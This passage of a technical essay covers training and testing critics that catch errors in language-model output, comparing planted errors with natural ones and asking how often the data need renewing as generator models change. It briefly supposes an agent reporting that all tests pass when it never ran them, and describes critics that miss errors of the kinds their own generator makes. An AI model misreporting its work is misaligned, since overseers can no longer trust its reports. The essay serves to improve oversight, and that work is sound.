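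Unrealistic errors can still be useful in the first phase of training. Cotet and colleagues used a spellchecker to generate artificial errors in Romanian, for which they had collected only about 10,000 real sentence pairs. Among errors that ERRANT sorts by part of speech, changed nouns made up 46% of the artificial errors and 5% of the real ones, while punctuation made up 0.4% of the artificial errors and 24% of the real ones. The total variation distance over these types is about 0.53. Pre-training on 10 million artificial pairs and then training on real ones gave an F0.5 of 53.8, compared with 44.4 for training on real pairs alone. The pre-trained model was also much larger, so the artificial errors don't account for all of the 9-point difference.

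The planting method tends to matter less when correctors finish training on more real data. In White and Rozovskaya's FCE results, the gap between the two methods shrank from 6.4 points with no real data to 0.6 points with 14 million real tokens. Stahlberg and Kumar found a 19-point gap between tagged and untagged errors after pre-training on Wikipedia sentences. With web text and a final phase on real errors, the gap was 1 to 3 points. A team that compares planting methods before the final phase could put a lot of effort into a difference that mostly disappears after it.

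### Errors written by language models

A team can now ask a language model to make mistakes, but it may not get the mix it expects. In *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (2025), 52% of the grammatical errors that a model added were related to verbs, and more than 80% of the examples contained two or three errors. In both of White and Rozovskaya's learner corpora, the five verb types together make up about 18% of errors. The categories may not match exactly, and people write differently on their phones, but a difference this large is worth checking.

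When Luhtaru and colleagues first asked GPT-3.5 for errors, using two examples and a setting that made its output predictable, some types of error never appeared. They improved the prompt by naming the missing types and adding two more examples, and they made the output more random. *Towards the Development of Balanced Synthetic Data for Correcting Grammatical Errors* (2025) aims for a balanced set of Arabic errors by combining a model that tags error types with one that generates errors.

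It is still difficult to cover every error type while keeping precise control. In *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026) needed to control the type, rate and position of the errors in their prompts, so they generated them with rules, using frequencies from learner corpora. Their four types (determiners, prepositions, verbs and spelling) account for only 37% to 43% of the corrections in those corpora.

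A language model can also make errors as it writes, so nobody has to add them afterwards. In *Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring*, Nguyen (2026) trained a Qwen model on learners' essays with every error labelled. The model wrote new essays with its own labelled errors, and a program removed the labels. The mix of errors was broadly similar to that in real essays, but the errors were generally less frequent.

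Nguyen used these essays to train programs that grade writing. With the larger training sets, the essays gave better results than essays generated without error labels in 11 of 12 comparisons, but sets of only 50 or 100 essays showed no clear benefit. The model sometimes mislabeled errors, which didn't matter for grading but would matter for a critic that needed the labels as reference errors.

The opposite approach is to keep people's own errors and have a model write the corrections. Kovalchuk, Romanyshyn and Ivaniuk (2025), in *Introducing OmniGEC*, did this with Reddit posts in 11 languages and Ukrainian posts from Telegram. GPT-4o-mini wrote three corrected versions of each text and merged them into one. The researchers also collected corrections people had made on Wikipedia.

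Native speakers graded 1,500 Ukrainian corrections from each source on a scale from 1 to 5. The model's corrections averaged 3.52 on Reddit and 3.66 on Telegram, and the Wikipedia edits averaged 3.05. Many of the Wikipedia edits updated dates, figures or other facts instead of correcting grammar. Bug detectors have the same problem when style changes count as bug fixes. The grades don't show that the model corrects better than a careful person would. Kovalchuk and colleagues also didn't have people grade the other ten languages.

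### How far the precedent applies to critics

The mix of errors that learners make is fairly stable. The total variation distance between the FCE corpus and the W&I+LOCNESS training data is 0.12, calculated from the shares that White and Rozovskaya list for 25 error types. Punctuation and spelling account for more than half of that distance. The FCE corpus was published in 2011, and Nguyen still used it in 2026. A language model's errors can change with each release, so a mix of planted errors carefully matched to one model may soon describe a model that nobody uses any more.

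Most grammatical corrections are also local. A reader can correct "a lot of sheeps" without looking beyond the sentence or changing the rest of the text. The misread `hot_spell` has no single wrong word, and the false cosine identity led to the steps that followed it. This makes it harder to train a corruption model for critics, because such a model learns from pairs that differ only in the error, and a correct answer may share very little with one that misread the request. Imitation may also get worse as tasks get harder. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, the simulated errors were more varied but less student-like on the problems that students struggled with most.

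Developers of critics can collect natural errors more easily than developers of grammar correctors, because sampling a million answers from a generator is easier than getting a million new essays from learners. They lack only the labels. Keeping the natural errors and having a model label them, as OmniGEC does, may therefore suit critics better than planting ever more realistic errors. The labels would need more checking than grammar corrections do, because a model can overlook a reasoning mistake that it would have made itself.

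The case for finishing with real errors probably carries over to critics, since it doesn't depend on errors being local or stable. It may be stronger for them, because collecting a small sample of natural errors after each release is easier than building a new corruption model. The advice to prefer variety to an exact mix in the first phase is less certain to carry over. ERRANT's 25 types cover grammar well enough that planting all types equally makes sense, but no comparable list exists for reasoning errors. A team could plant every type on its list and still leave out its generator's actual misconceptions.

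## Narrowing a gap that has been found

The remedy depends on which check failed. If a critic finds planted errors by recognising signs of editing, changing the proportions of the error types won't help. Similarly, making boundary errors subtler won't teach a critic to notice when a model has misread a request.

### Correcting the mix

In the earlier example, boundary errors made up too much of the planted set and misread requests too little. A team can correct this by weighting each planted error by its type's natural share divided by its planted share:

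| Type of error | Planted | Natural | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong comparison or boundary | 60% | 20% | 1/3 |
| Wrong variable | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| Misread request | 10% | 50% | 5 |

If a critic catches 90% of the boundary errors, 80% of the wrong variables and 40% of the misread requests, its recall is 82% before weighting and 62% after.

The weighted figure is less certain, because half of it now depends on a tenth of the errors. The effective sample size is roughly the number of unweighted errors that would give an equally certain estimate. For weights *w*ᵢ it is

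(Σ *w*ᵢ)² / Σ *w*ᵢ².

For the 1,000 planted errors, the weights add up to 200 + 300 + 500 = 1,000, and the squared weights add up to 67 + 300 + 2,500 = 2,867. The effective sample size is 1,000² / 2,867, or about 350, so the 1,000 errors give about as much information as 350 equally weighted ones. If the team planted another 400 misread requests and recalculated the weights, the effective sample size would rise to about 1,150.

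Reweighting planted errors cannot add types of error that were never planted. *Artificial Error Generation with Machine Translation and Syntactic Patterns* reports that the types in one earlier project on planting grammatical errors covered only 35.74% of the errors in a standard training set, so reweighting those types would still leave out the other 64%.

Weighting doesn't change how subtle the errors within a type are, either. If the critic catches 40% of the planted misreadings but would catch only 20% of the natural ones, the weighted recall is still 62%, while the true recall is 52%.

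Training a corrector on more errors of one type may not improve its performance on that type. *Controllable Data Synthesis Method for Grammatical Error Correction* (2019) tried different mixes of missing, unnecessary and replaced words in 1.25 million artificial examples. Adding missing-word errors helped correctors with missing words. But when replacements made up 60% of the planted errors, close to the 59% in the real data, the extra replacements improved performance on the other two types instead.

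If nobody has measured the natural mix of errors, a team can at least stop one type from dominating. Chi and Wang did this with their 20,000 corrupted reasoning chains by cutting back the errors their templates produced most often and keeping rarer ones, such as circular references.

### Making errors harder without overshooting

Methods such as SPC and BugLab make planted errors harder to catch, but a test set should match the difficulty of natural errors. Suppose half of the natural errors are hard for a reference critic, but only 200 of 1,000 planted errors are. Keeping those 200 and a random 200 of the easy ones leaves a planted set that is also half hard. The match holds only for that critic, and this method doesn't work if none of the planted errors are hard.

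Selecting for difficulty also concentrates labeling mistakes. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 planted errors don't make the answer wrong, and the critic rightly accepts all 50. If it also misses 10% of the other 950, it accepts 145 answers, about a third of which contain no error. Training on these "hard" errors would teach the critic to object to correct work.

The filter in *SPC* reduces this risk by keeping an altered step only if every attempt to finish the solution from it fails, but this also discards mistakes from which a model can sometimes recover. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* penalises the agent that plants bugs if the other agent always repairs a bug or never does. A bug that the other agent never repairs may be very subtle, or it may come with a test that no reasonable program would pass.

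### Removing traces of editing

Harmless edits can help in training as well as in testing. If the training data include many edited answers that are still correct, the critic can no longer identify wrong answers just by detecting edits. It could still rely on traces like the stray 48, which appear only when an edit causes an error.

Another approach is to create errors by editing the source and leaving the answer's text unchanged. *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (2024) describes a system that answers questions from a list of arguments. Natural errors were rare, so the researchers took 312 error-free examples and edited the lists. Removing an argument left the answer with an unsupported claim, and adding one created an omission.

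Paraphrasing the answers so that they copied less of the list's wording lowered the AUROC of a simple word-overlap measure from 0.772 to 0.680 for unsupported claims and from 0.890 to 0.746 for omissions. A trained classifier's AUROC stayed above 0.97 for both, so it didn't depend much on copied words.

The same method works for code. A team could keep the correct `hot_spell` and change the request so that days of 30 degrees or more count, which makes the `>` wrong. But this only produces answers that would have been right for a slightly different request, and a critic might learn to spot the edited requests.

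### Letting errors arise during a task

Planted errors may also lack the context in which natural errors occur, and moving them may not be enough to narrow the gap. Wu, Kapur and colleagues mention in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* that they tried more complex ways of choosing where to plant errors, but self-correction did not improve.

Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025), in *BugPilot*, tried a more thorough change. They gave a coding agent that used Claude Sonnet 4 a collection of 128 Python projects and one of two instructions:

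- **BugInstruct:** introduce a subtle bug that breaks an existing test and is hard to find by reading the code.
- **FeatAdd:** choose a new feature and add it, with related changes in at least two files, without breaking anything.

If the tests still passed, the agent kept changing the code until one failed. A language model then wrote a bug report from the failing tests' output. The FeatAdd bugs are natural errors in the sense used here, because the agent was trying to write working code. Belikova and Rykov would probably call them semi-natural, since the researchers arranged the conditions to get more of them.

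Sonwane and colleagues compared these bugs with two existing collections. SWE-smith plants bugs by applying rules, having a model rewrite single functions or undoing past changes. R2E-Gym recreates bugs by reverting changes that people made. The natural benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, 500 real GitHub problems that engineers had judged solvable. The table gives the share of bugs that each model fixed with the same tools, and the average size of the code change stored with each bug:

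| | SWE-bench Verified | R2E-Gym | SWE-smith | BugInstruct | FeatAdd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.9% | 63.5% | 65.9% | 54.6% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 | 65.7% | 68.7% | 77.5% | 67.8% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 29.3% | 32.8% | 29.4% | 13.4% | 18.5% |
| Size of change (tokens) | 394 | 353 | 598 | 435 | 4,376 |

Sonwane and colleagues describe the FeatAdd bugs, which were unintended, as the hardest for all three models, but GPT-4o fixed fewer of the bugs that were requested. More importantly, a harder bug isn't necessarily a more natural one. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed SWE-smith bugs and SWE-bench problems at about the same rate, but its rate for FeatAdd bugs was 25 percentage points lower. By this measure, the unintended bugs were the least like the natural ones in SWE-bench.

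### Were the unintended bugs more natural?

The claim that FeatAdd bugs are more natural is based mainly on their types. According to White's (2025) blog post on *BugPilot*, OpenAI's o3 model summarised the bugs and grouped them into ten categories. SWE-smith's bugs were often faulty conditions, while BugInstruct's mostly involved outdated stored values or data that two parts of a program shared by mistake. FeatAdd's were spread more evenly across the categories, much like those in R2E-Gym and SWE-bench Verified.

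However, the BugInstruct prompt had suggested shared references, global variables and objects that change deep inside a chain of calls. BugInstruct's narrow mix of bugs may therefore come from those suggestions rather than from planting bugs on request. A fairer comparison would use a prompt without examples, or one whose examples covered all ten categories. The model that assigned the categories also had access to each code change, so it could often have guessed which collection a bug came from.

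The table's sizes for FeatAdd and SWE-bench Verified measure different things, so the fact that a FeatAdd change is 11 times as long doesn't show that FeatAdd bugs are unnatural. SWE-bench pairs each problem with the change that fixed it, whereas the FeatAdd figure covers the whole change that introduced the bug. That change includes the new feature, and about half of the added or edited lines are documentation. The bug itself could be a single wrong line. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to measure the smallest fix for each FeatAdd bug, or find the original changes that introduced the SWE-bench bugs.

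Some of the FeatAdd "bugs" are working features that fail outdated tests. Sonwane and colleagues print nine examples. In one, the agent added a new category of fake data to a library, and a test failed because it expected the old list. In another, a test failed with the message "congrats, you improved a contrast!" because the colours had become easier to read. A person adding these features would have updated the tests. Such cases may also explain part of FeatAdd's low solve rates, and a critic trained on them could learn to reject working features.

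### What training on the bugs achieved

To measure the value of each kind of bug, Sonwane and colleagues first trained a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters on 5,621 successful repairs by Claude Sonnet 4, all of bugs from R2E-Gym and SWE-smith. They then added about 1,200 repairs from one source at a time and tested the result on SWE-bench Verified:

| Extra training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
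| None | 49.9% |
| R2E-Gym | 50.7% |
| SWE-smith | 50.5% |
| BugInstruct | 49.9% |
| FeatAdd | 51.9% |

FeatAdd did best, but its lead over R2E-Gym was 1.2 points, or about six of the 500 problems. The same extra FeatAdd data lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 41.1% to 40.4%. Reinforcement learning on FeatAdd bugs gave slightly better results, 52.4% for the larger model and 42.2% for the smaller one. The larger model scored highest, 54.6%, when trained on FeatAdd together with additional repairs from the two older collections.

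*BugPilot* also claims to need half as much data as other methods. Its abstract compares 1,200 bugs with 3,000, which is 40%, while its introduction compares 1,200 repair attempts with 2,300. The 1,200 are attempts, since the paper lists only 785 FeatAdd bugs and several attempts could be at the same bug. The 2,300 matches the number of successful BugInstruct attempts available, but the methods section describes additional training sets of equal size. The table is therefore evidence that FeatAdd data were slightly better per example, not that half as much was enough. An abstract on the ICLR conference's website omits the comparison of data sizes and gives a gain of "over 4%", which could be the same 2.1 points expressed as a percentage of 49.9.

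All these results are about fixing bugs. The model being trained was given a description of the bug and could run the code, whereas a critic has to notice the bug in the first place. FeatAdd could still be useful for training critics, because many code reviewers now have to find bugs inside large changes made by coding agents. Someone would first have to remove the outdated tests and mark the faulty lines.

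### Adding natural errors to the training data

Whatever the remaining gap, a team can add some natural errors to its training data. Richter and Wehrheim (2022), in *Can we learn from developer mistakes?*, varied the amounts of both kinds. They trained a model to find and repair bugs in Python functions that a developer could fix by changing one word or symbol. They had mutants of 360,000 functions and about 33,000 real fixes. Like He and colleagues, they trained on planted bugs first and real ones second:

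| Training | Real bugs found and repaired | Mutants found and repaired | Correct functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real bugs only | 12.7% | 2.4% | 19.3% |
| Mutants only | 25.1% | 77.4% | 33.4% |
| Mutants, then mutants of repaired functions | 27.7% | 79.0% | 27.7% |
| Mutants, then real bugs | 39.0% | 67.1% | 29.5% |

For the third row, they planted mutants in functions whose real bugs developers had already fixed. The planted bugs had realistic surroundings, but produced only about a fifth of the improvement that the real bugs did. Training on real bugs also lowered the score on mutants, so a team that tested only on mutants would have rejected the best model.

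Adding more real fixes helped throughout the range tested, from 334 to almost 30,000, and about 1,000 were enough to make a difference. Adding more mutants also helped, up to a limit of 100 per function. Raising the limit from 5 to 100 helped about as much as adding 3,300 real fixes, and mutants are far easier to produce. Raising it to 1,000 made the results worse, probably because the few functions with very many possible mutants began to dominate the data.

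He and colleagues found that recall fell when they added a small number of real bugs. Richter and Wehrheim think their own recall rose mainly because they used equal numbers of faulty and correct functions in both phases. But their model also flagged 30% of correct functions, which would be far too many where bugs are rare. A team therefore has to choose the share of correct answers as well as the share of natural errors.

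### How much weight to give each kind

A large planted set can easily drown out a small natural one. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, show why with a simple problem, estimating an average from *n* real measurements and *m* substitutes whose true average is off by *b*. If every measurement has a variance of 1 and counts equally, the expected squared error is

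(*m* / (*n* + *m*))² *b*² + 1 / (*n* + *m*).

More substitutes reduce the second term, which is due to chance, but they pull the estimate towards the wrong average. The next table applies the formula to 100 real measurements and *b*² = 0.02. Errors are relative to using the real measurements alone:

| Substitutes | Error with equal weights | Best total weight for the substitutes | Error with the best weight |
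|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 89% | 20% | 80% |
| 100 | 100% | 25% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 174% | 32% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 197% | 33% | 67% |

With equal weights, 1,000 substitutes do more harm than good. With the best weight, more substitutes always help, although the benefit soon levels off. In practice nobody knows *b*, so Jain and colleagues recommend choosing the weight that gives the lowest error on real data held out from training. This method came close to the best possible weight in their experiments. They tested it on data that included film reviews and images, but not on critics or planted errors.

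Planted errors can also fill gaps in natural data. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025) added 100 synthetic examples of each of 25 important types of security flaw to a training set of real flaws, and a detector's accuracy rose from 76.7% to 87.4%. The extra examples changed the size and the balance of the training set, so either could explain the improvement. In *VulScribeR* (2024), adding more planted flaws improved detectors' F1 scores in 11 of 12 cases. But going from 5,000 to 10,000 flaws gained at most 3.3 points in the cases with published figures, and precision stayed below 18%.

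Poorly labelled natural errors may be less useful for training than planted ones. *OS-Oracle* (2025) trained critics to judge actions on computer and phone screens, using 50,000 correct actions and 50,000 wrong ones. Critics trained on synthetic wrong actions did clearly better than critics trained on actions that GPT-4o had labelled as wrong. One possible reason is that GPT-4o sometimes labelled a correct action as wrong.

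### Keeping some natural errors for testing

A team that trains on all its natural errors has none left to test whether the remedy worked, and planted errors are a poor substitute. *DeepMutants* (2021) describes bug detectors trained on mutants chosen to fit the surrounding code. Further training on the kind of planted bugs used for validation improved a detector's performance on planted wrong-variable bugs by nearly 37%, but made it about 8% worse at locating real ones.

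If natural errors are very scarce, all of them should go into the test. *HalluPeer* had only 20, which two experts found by reading the reviews without seeing any detector's output. Even a detector that catches all 20 could have a true recall as low as about 83%, and a smaller test set would leave more uncertainty. With 300 natural errors, a team could use 100 for training, 50 to choose the weights and 150 for the final test. A measured recall of 70% would then have a margin of error of about 7 points either way.

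Related errors have to stay in the same group. If the test includes the misread `hot_spell`, the training data shouldn't include a planted variant of the same misreading. *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a strict version of this rule for a model that reads text in images. The developers study the model's mistakes on training images and create new examples with the same difficulties. They keep each source image together with its near-duplicates and synthetic variants, and exclude the validation images from every round of training and synthesis. After each round, they test the model on the same fixed set of hard images and check separately that it hasn't become worse at anything else.

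## Renewing the data as models change

When developers replace a generator, its successor may make fewer errors, a different mix of errors, or errors of the same kinds that are harder to notice. A planted set that matched the old generator can then stop matching. Suppose a team runs the same critic on natural errors from two successive generators:

| Type of error | Old share | Old recall | New share | New recall |
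|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong comparison or boundary | 50% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Wrong variable | 30% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Misread request | 20% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| **All errors** | | **79%** | | **58%** |

Recall falls by 21 points, from 79% to 58%. If recall on each error type had stayed the same, the new mix of errors would have lowered overall recall to 64%. The mix therefore accounts for 15 points of the fall, and subtler misreadings account for the other 6. Planting more misread requests addresses the change in mix, but addressing the rest requires planting subtler ones.

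A lower error rate mainly affects precision. As errors become rarer, a larger share of the critic's flags are false alarms, even if the kinds of errors stay the same.

Generators also take on longer tasks, which can bring new kinds of error. McAleese and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that their evaluation used short pieces of code and didn't represent the agents they expected in future. An agent that has worked for an hour might report that all tests pass when it never ran them. The code may be fine, so a critic has to compare the report with the record of what the agent did. A team that planted bugs only in single functions has no examples of false reports like this, and reweighting its data can't supply them.

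### How quickly the mix can change

Some of the most detailed figures on successive models come from *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler, 2025), a study from Sonar, which sells a tool for checking code automatically. Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler ran the tool on Java programs that five models had written for the same 4,442 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 had slightly fewer bugs per thousand lines than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (1.14 against 1.22), but the mix of bug types changed much more. Concurrency bugs, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time, rose from 1.4% to 9.8% of the total. Control-flow mistakes, such as conditions that are always true, fell from 23.6% to 14.8%. The total variation distance between the two models' mixes, over Sonar's 12 categories, is 0.17, about twice what chance would produce in samples of this size.

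Sarkar, in *New data on code quality*, an undated post for Sonar, gives figures for later models on a similar number of Java tasks. The table shows bugs per million lines of code, with the first two columns calculated from Sabra and colleagues' counts and percentages:

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.1 High | GPT-5.2 High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control-flow mistakes | 285 | 167 | 152 | 98 | 22 |
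| Concurrency bugs | 17 | 111 | 129 | 241 | 470 |
| Resource leaks | 101 | 170 | 195 | 51 | 86 |

All five models came out between February and December 2025. The rates changed little from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, but the ratio of concurrency bugs to control-flow mistakes rose from about 2.5 in GPT-5.1 to 21 in GPT-5.2. A team can't know in advance which release will make its mix of planted errors obsolete.

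Concurrency bugs, which occur only in programs that do more than one thing at a time, may have become more common because newer models write more ambitious programs. Sarkar notes that stronger models tend to attempt more sophisticated solutions, and GPT-5.2 wrote more code than any other model in that comparison.

Simple logical slips seem to be declining in some models. Control-flow mistakes made up 48% of GPT-4o's bugs in Sabra and colleagues' data, but roughly 24% of GPT-5's with minimal reasoning, according to Sonar. The bugs that remain can be more serious. The share of bugs in Sonar's most severe class rose from 7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 14% for Sonnet 4, although these figures don't show whether the bugs were harder to notice.

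These are a vendor's own data, and Sonar's tool finds only bugs that match its rules. It can't detect when a program does something other than what was requested, so the figures leave out many of the errors a team most needs a critic to catch.

Published error lists are unlikely to cover new models in time. The latest version of *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) covers 126 studies up to June 2026. GPT models appear in 108 of them, but Claude and Gemini each appear in fewer than 10%. Half of the studies use existing public datasets such as HumanEval, a collection of Python exercises. Like the 2024 taxonomy of model-written bugs, these studies are more useful as a checklist of error types than as a source for how common each type is now.

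### Current models also differ from one another

A planted set can also become outdated when a team switches to another company's model. Caridad (2026), in *Models are worse at reviewing their own code*, compares bugs in 500 pull requests by Claude Code and 500 by OpenAI's Codex. These data also come from a vendor, Greptile, which employs Caridad, sells code review and has built a feature on the results. Missing behaviour or wrong data accounted for 35.1% of the bugs in Claude's pull requests and 24.2% in Codex's, while failures in error handling made up 18.4% of Claude's and 22.6% of Codex's. The total variation distance between the two models' bug distributions, over all eight categories, is 0.14.

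GPT-5.5 found more of the severe bugs in Claude's code than Claude Opus 4.7 did, while Opus found more of those in Codex's code. Caridad suggests that each model tends to overlook the types of bug it often writes. The published figures give this only limited support. If a reviewer's recall on each type of bug didn't depend on which model wrote the code, the different mixes of bug types would put GPT-5.5 about 0.5 points ahead on Claude's code and Opus about 0.6 points ahead on Codex's. The actual leads add up to at least 5 points, so the mix of bug types explains less than a quarter of the combined lead.

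This calculation is rough because the recall figures cover only severe bugs, while the shares may cover all bugs. Still, some of the difference probably lies within the types, for example because a model is less likely to notice missing behaviour in its own code than in another model's. A team could therefore match all eight proportions exactly and still have a planted set that was too easy.

### When errors of the same kind get harder

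In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how hard different models' errors are to catch. They had 15 models solve problems and judge one another's solutions. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong solutions but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, so problem difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap.

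Weaker models more often contradicted themselves or made other surface errors. Stronger models tended to carry an early mistake, such as a missed case, through an otherwise consistent solution. The misread `hot_spell` is similar, because all its code fits the misreading.

The experiment compares models of different strength, so it doesn't show how much errors change from one release to the next. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B may also share blind spots because they come from the same developer, although Zhou and colleagues found the same trend for nearly all the judges.

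Wrong answer keys could exaggerate the trend too. Suppose 1% of the keys are wrong and the generator answers those problems correctly. If it gets 20% of the other problems wrong, about 5% of its supposed errors are correct answers. If it gets only 2% wrong, about a third are. A critic that rightly accepts these answers appears to miss more errors, so a team has to check its labels more carefully as its generator improves.

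### Old checkers on new mathematics

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, tested checkers on 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They published the test in October 2025, less than a year after ProcessBench, whose solutions came from weaker Qwen and Llama models. The table compares scores for finding the first faulty step, using the same formula for both tests:

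| Checker | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 8.4 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 36.4 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.0 | 2.5 |

The first three are process reward models trained on solutions by older models. That training data may not fully explain the drop, because the drop was even larger for Llama-3.3-70B, a general-purpose model. Its published scores on Hard2Verify imply that it accepted about 98% of the fully correct solutions and located the first error in only about 1% of the faulty ones.

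Hard2Verify also has more difficult problems, and 78.5% of its samples are open-ended, compared with 10.3% in ProcessBench. Its labellers also rejected steps that lacked sufficient justification. We therefore can't tell how much of the drop came from outdated training data. To find out, researchers could have a current model solve ProcessBench's problems, then label its errors under ProcessBench's original rules.

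Detecting errors in longer reasoning requires a separate test. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides one, built from long solutions by models such as QwQ and DeepSeek-R1. A team whose generator now reasons at length could use it while collecting errors from that generator.

### Why updating the critic isn't enough

While contractors were planting bugs for CriticGPT, OpenAI twice updated the critic they worked against. This kept the bugs difficult, because contractors had to look for ones that the newer critic still missed. But the procedure did not compare those bugs with ChatGPT's own. Contractors could plant many bugs involving an obscure library if the critic was weak on it, even if ChatGPT rarely made such bugs. They also had no particular reason to imitate a new kind of error, such as ignoring parts of long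 requests, if a new version of ChatGPT began to make it.

Giving contractors new answers to edit would update the code around the bugs, but not necessarily the bugs. McAleese and colleagues also combined several months of data into one training set, so the older bugs remained alongside the new ones.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) gives another reason to measure a critic on the generator's own errors. A critic can be excellent at catching random errors and still consistently accept certain mistakes that its generator tends to make, and repeated checks don't help with those. Suppose a critic has 80% recall on a single check of 100 errors. If it misses each error 20% of the time, independently on each check, only about one error remains after three checks. If it misses the same 20 errors every time, all 20 remain.

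### A renewal round

A renewal round should therefore start with the new generator. At each release, a team can:

1. Have the model answer a fixed set of old requests as well as current ones. The old requests show how the model has changed, and the current ones show how its work has changed.
2. Collect natural errors with the same screening method and labelling rules as last time. Labellers should also relabel some of the previous errors without knowing which round they came from.
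3. Run the existing critic several times on the errors from both rounds and on correct answers.
4. Compare recall by type and separate the effect of the mix from the effect of difficulty, as in the first table.
5. If recall has fallen by more than a limit chosen beforehand, plant new errors like the ones that the critic keeps missing, and retrain it.
6. Test the retrained critic on natural errors that the team did not use in step 5.

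Relabelling some old errors helps distinguish a change in the labellers from a change in the model that generates the errors. Tests and answer keys will still miss faulty steps behind correct answers. Waiting for developers to fix bugs can take too long, because a model can be replaced within months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's successor, for example, came out after about three months.

Before replanting, the team should check whether the critic found the errors but left them out of its report. Caridad describes a review in which GPT-5.5 identified a deadlock (two processes blocking each other indefinitely) in its reasoning but left it out of the final comments. Recall recovered when Caridad asked for around 7 to 10 comments per review. Changing the prompt is much less work than planting new bugs.

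### How many errors each round needs

To detect a fall in recall from *p*₁ to *p*₂, a team needs roughly this many errors in each round:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of seeing a change where there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size (80% power). For a fall from 80% to 65%, the formula gives

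7.84 × (0.16 + 0.2275) / 0.0225 = 135 errors.

A fall from 80% to 50% would take only 36 errors per round, but a fall from 80% to 75% would take about 1,090.

The team needs this many errors of each *type* that it wants to track. If misread requests make up 10% of the natural errors, the team needs to collect 1,350 errors to get 135 misread requests. If it tracks ten types and the comparisons are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one type will appear to change when none has. It makes sense to confirm an unexpected fall on a second sample before paying for new planted errors.

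Each round requires more outputs as generators improve. If the screen catches 60% of faulty outputs and experts keep 70% of those, as in the earlier collection example, collecting 135 errors takes about 6,400 outputs when 5% are faulty and about 32,000 when 1% are.

Expert time can cost far more than generating the outputs. Pandit and colleagues needed over 500 hours of work for their 200 solutions, or about 2.5 hours each. They had plenty of errors to label, since only four of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were entirely correct. If only one solution in ten were faulty and experts had to read them all, finding 135 faulty ones would take about 3,400 hours at 2.5 hours each. Most code takes much less time to check than an olympiad proof, but a team may still be unable to pay for a full round of checking for every model release.

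A large first round reduces the number of errors needed in later rounds. If the team has 500 natural errors from the original generator, it needs about 90 from the next one, instead of 135, to detect a fall in the critic's catch rate from 80% to 65%. This works only if the team runs the same critic on both sets, because a better critic could catch just as many errors even if they had become harder.

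### Can general skill outlast the error mix?

Renewing the data may be less necessary if a critic has learned to compare an answer with the request, redo calculations and look for counterexamples, because it can apply these skills to errors it has never seen. CriticGPT was trained mostly on planted bugs in code, but it also found natural bugs, as well as problems in answers that mostly weren't code.

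Recent results also suggest that much of a critic's skill comes from the underlying model. Zhou and colleagues found that models that were better at solving problems were generally better at judging solutions. On Hard2Verify, GPT-5 scored 69.7 with only a prompt, while the best process reward model, which has 72 billion parameters, scored 37.3. The general model gpt-oss-20B is much smaller than that reward model but scored 45.3. A team might therefore gain more from rebuilding its critic on a newer model than from planting new errors for the old one.

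Pandit and colleagues' results are also somewhat encouraging, because they show that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 recognised at least some of their own mistakes. For most problems, the models judged a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had solved correctly. Accepting every step would only have matched the share solved correctly. In Caridad's data, both reviewers found between 50% and 62% of the severe bugs in both agents' code, so neither failed badly when the code came from a different agent.

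General skill has limits, however. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the judges' accuracy on hard mathematics problems levelled off at around 65%, even as they got better at solving problems. GPT-4o was also little more useful than a 7-billion-parameter model for filtering strong generators' solutions. Some reasoning models are unreliable checkers without further training. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) describes cases where they solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the given solution, or repeated themselves until they ran out of space.

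A team with a strong general critic can reasonably retrain it less often. The team still needs fresh natural errors from each new model to check that the critic catches them, because the critic could score just as well at every release on errors planted for an older model.
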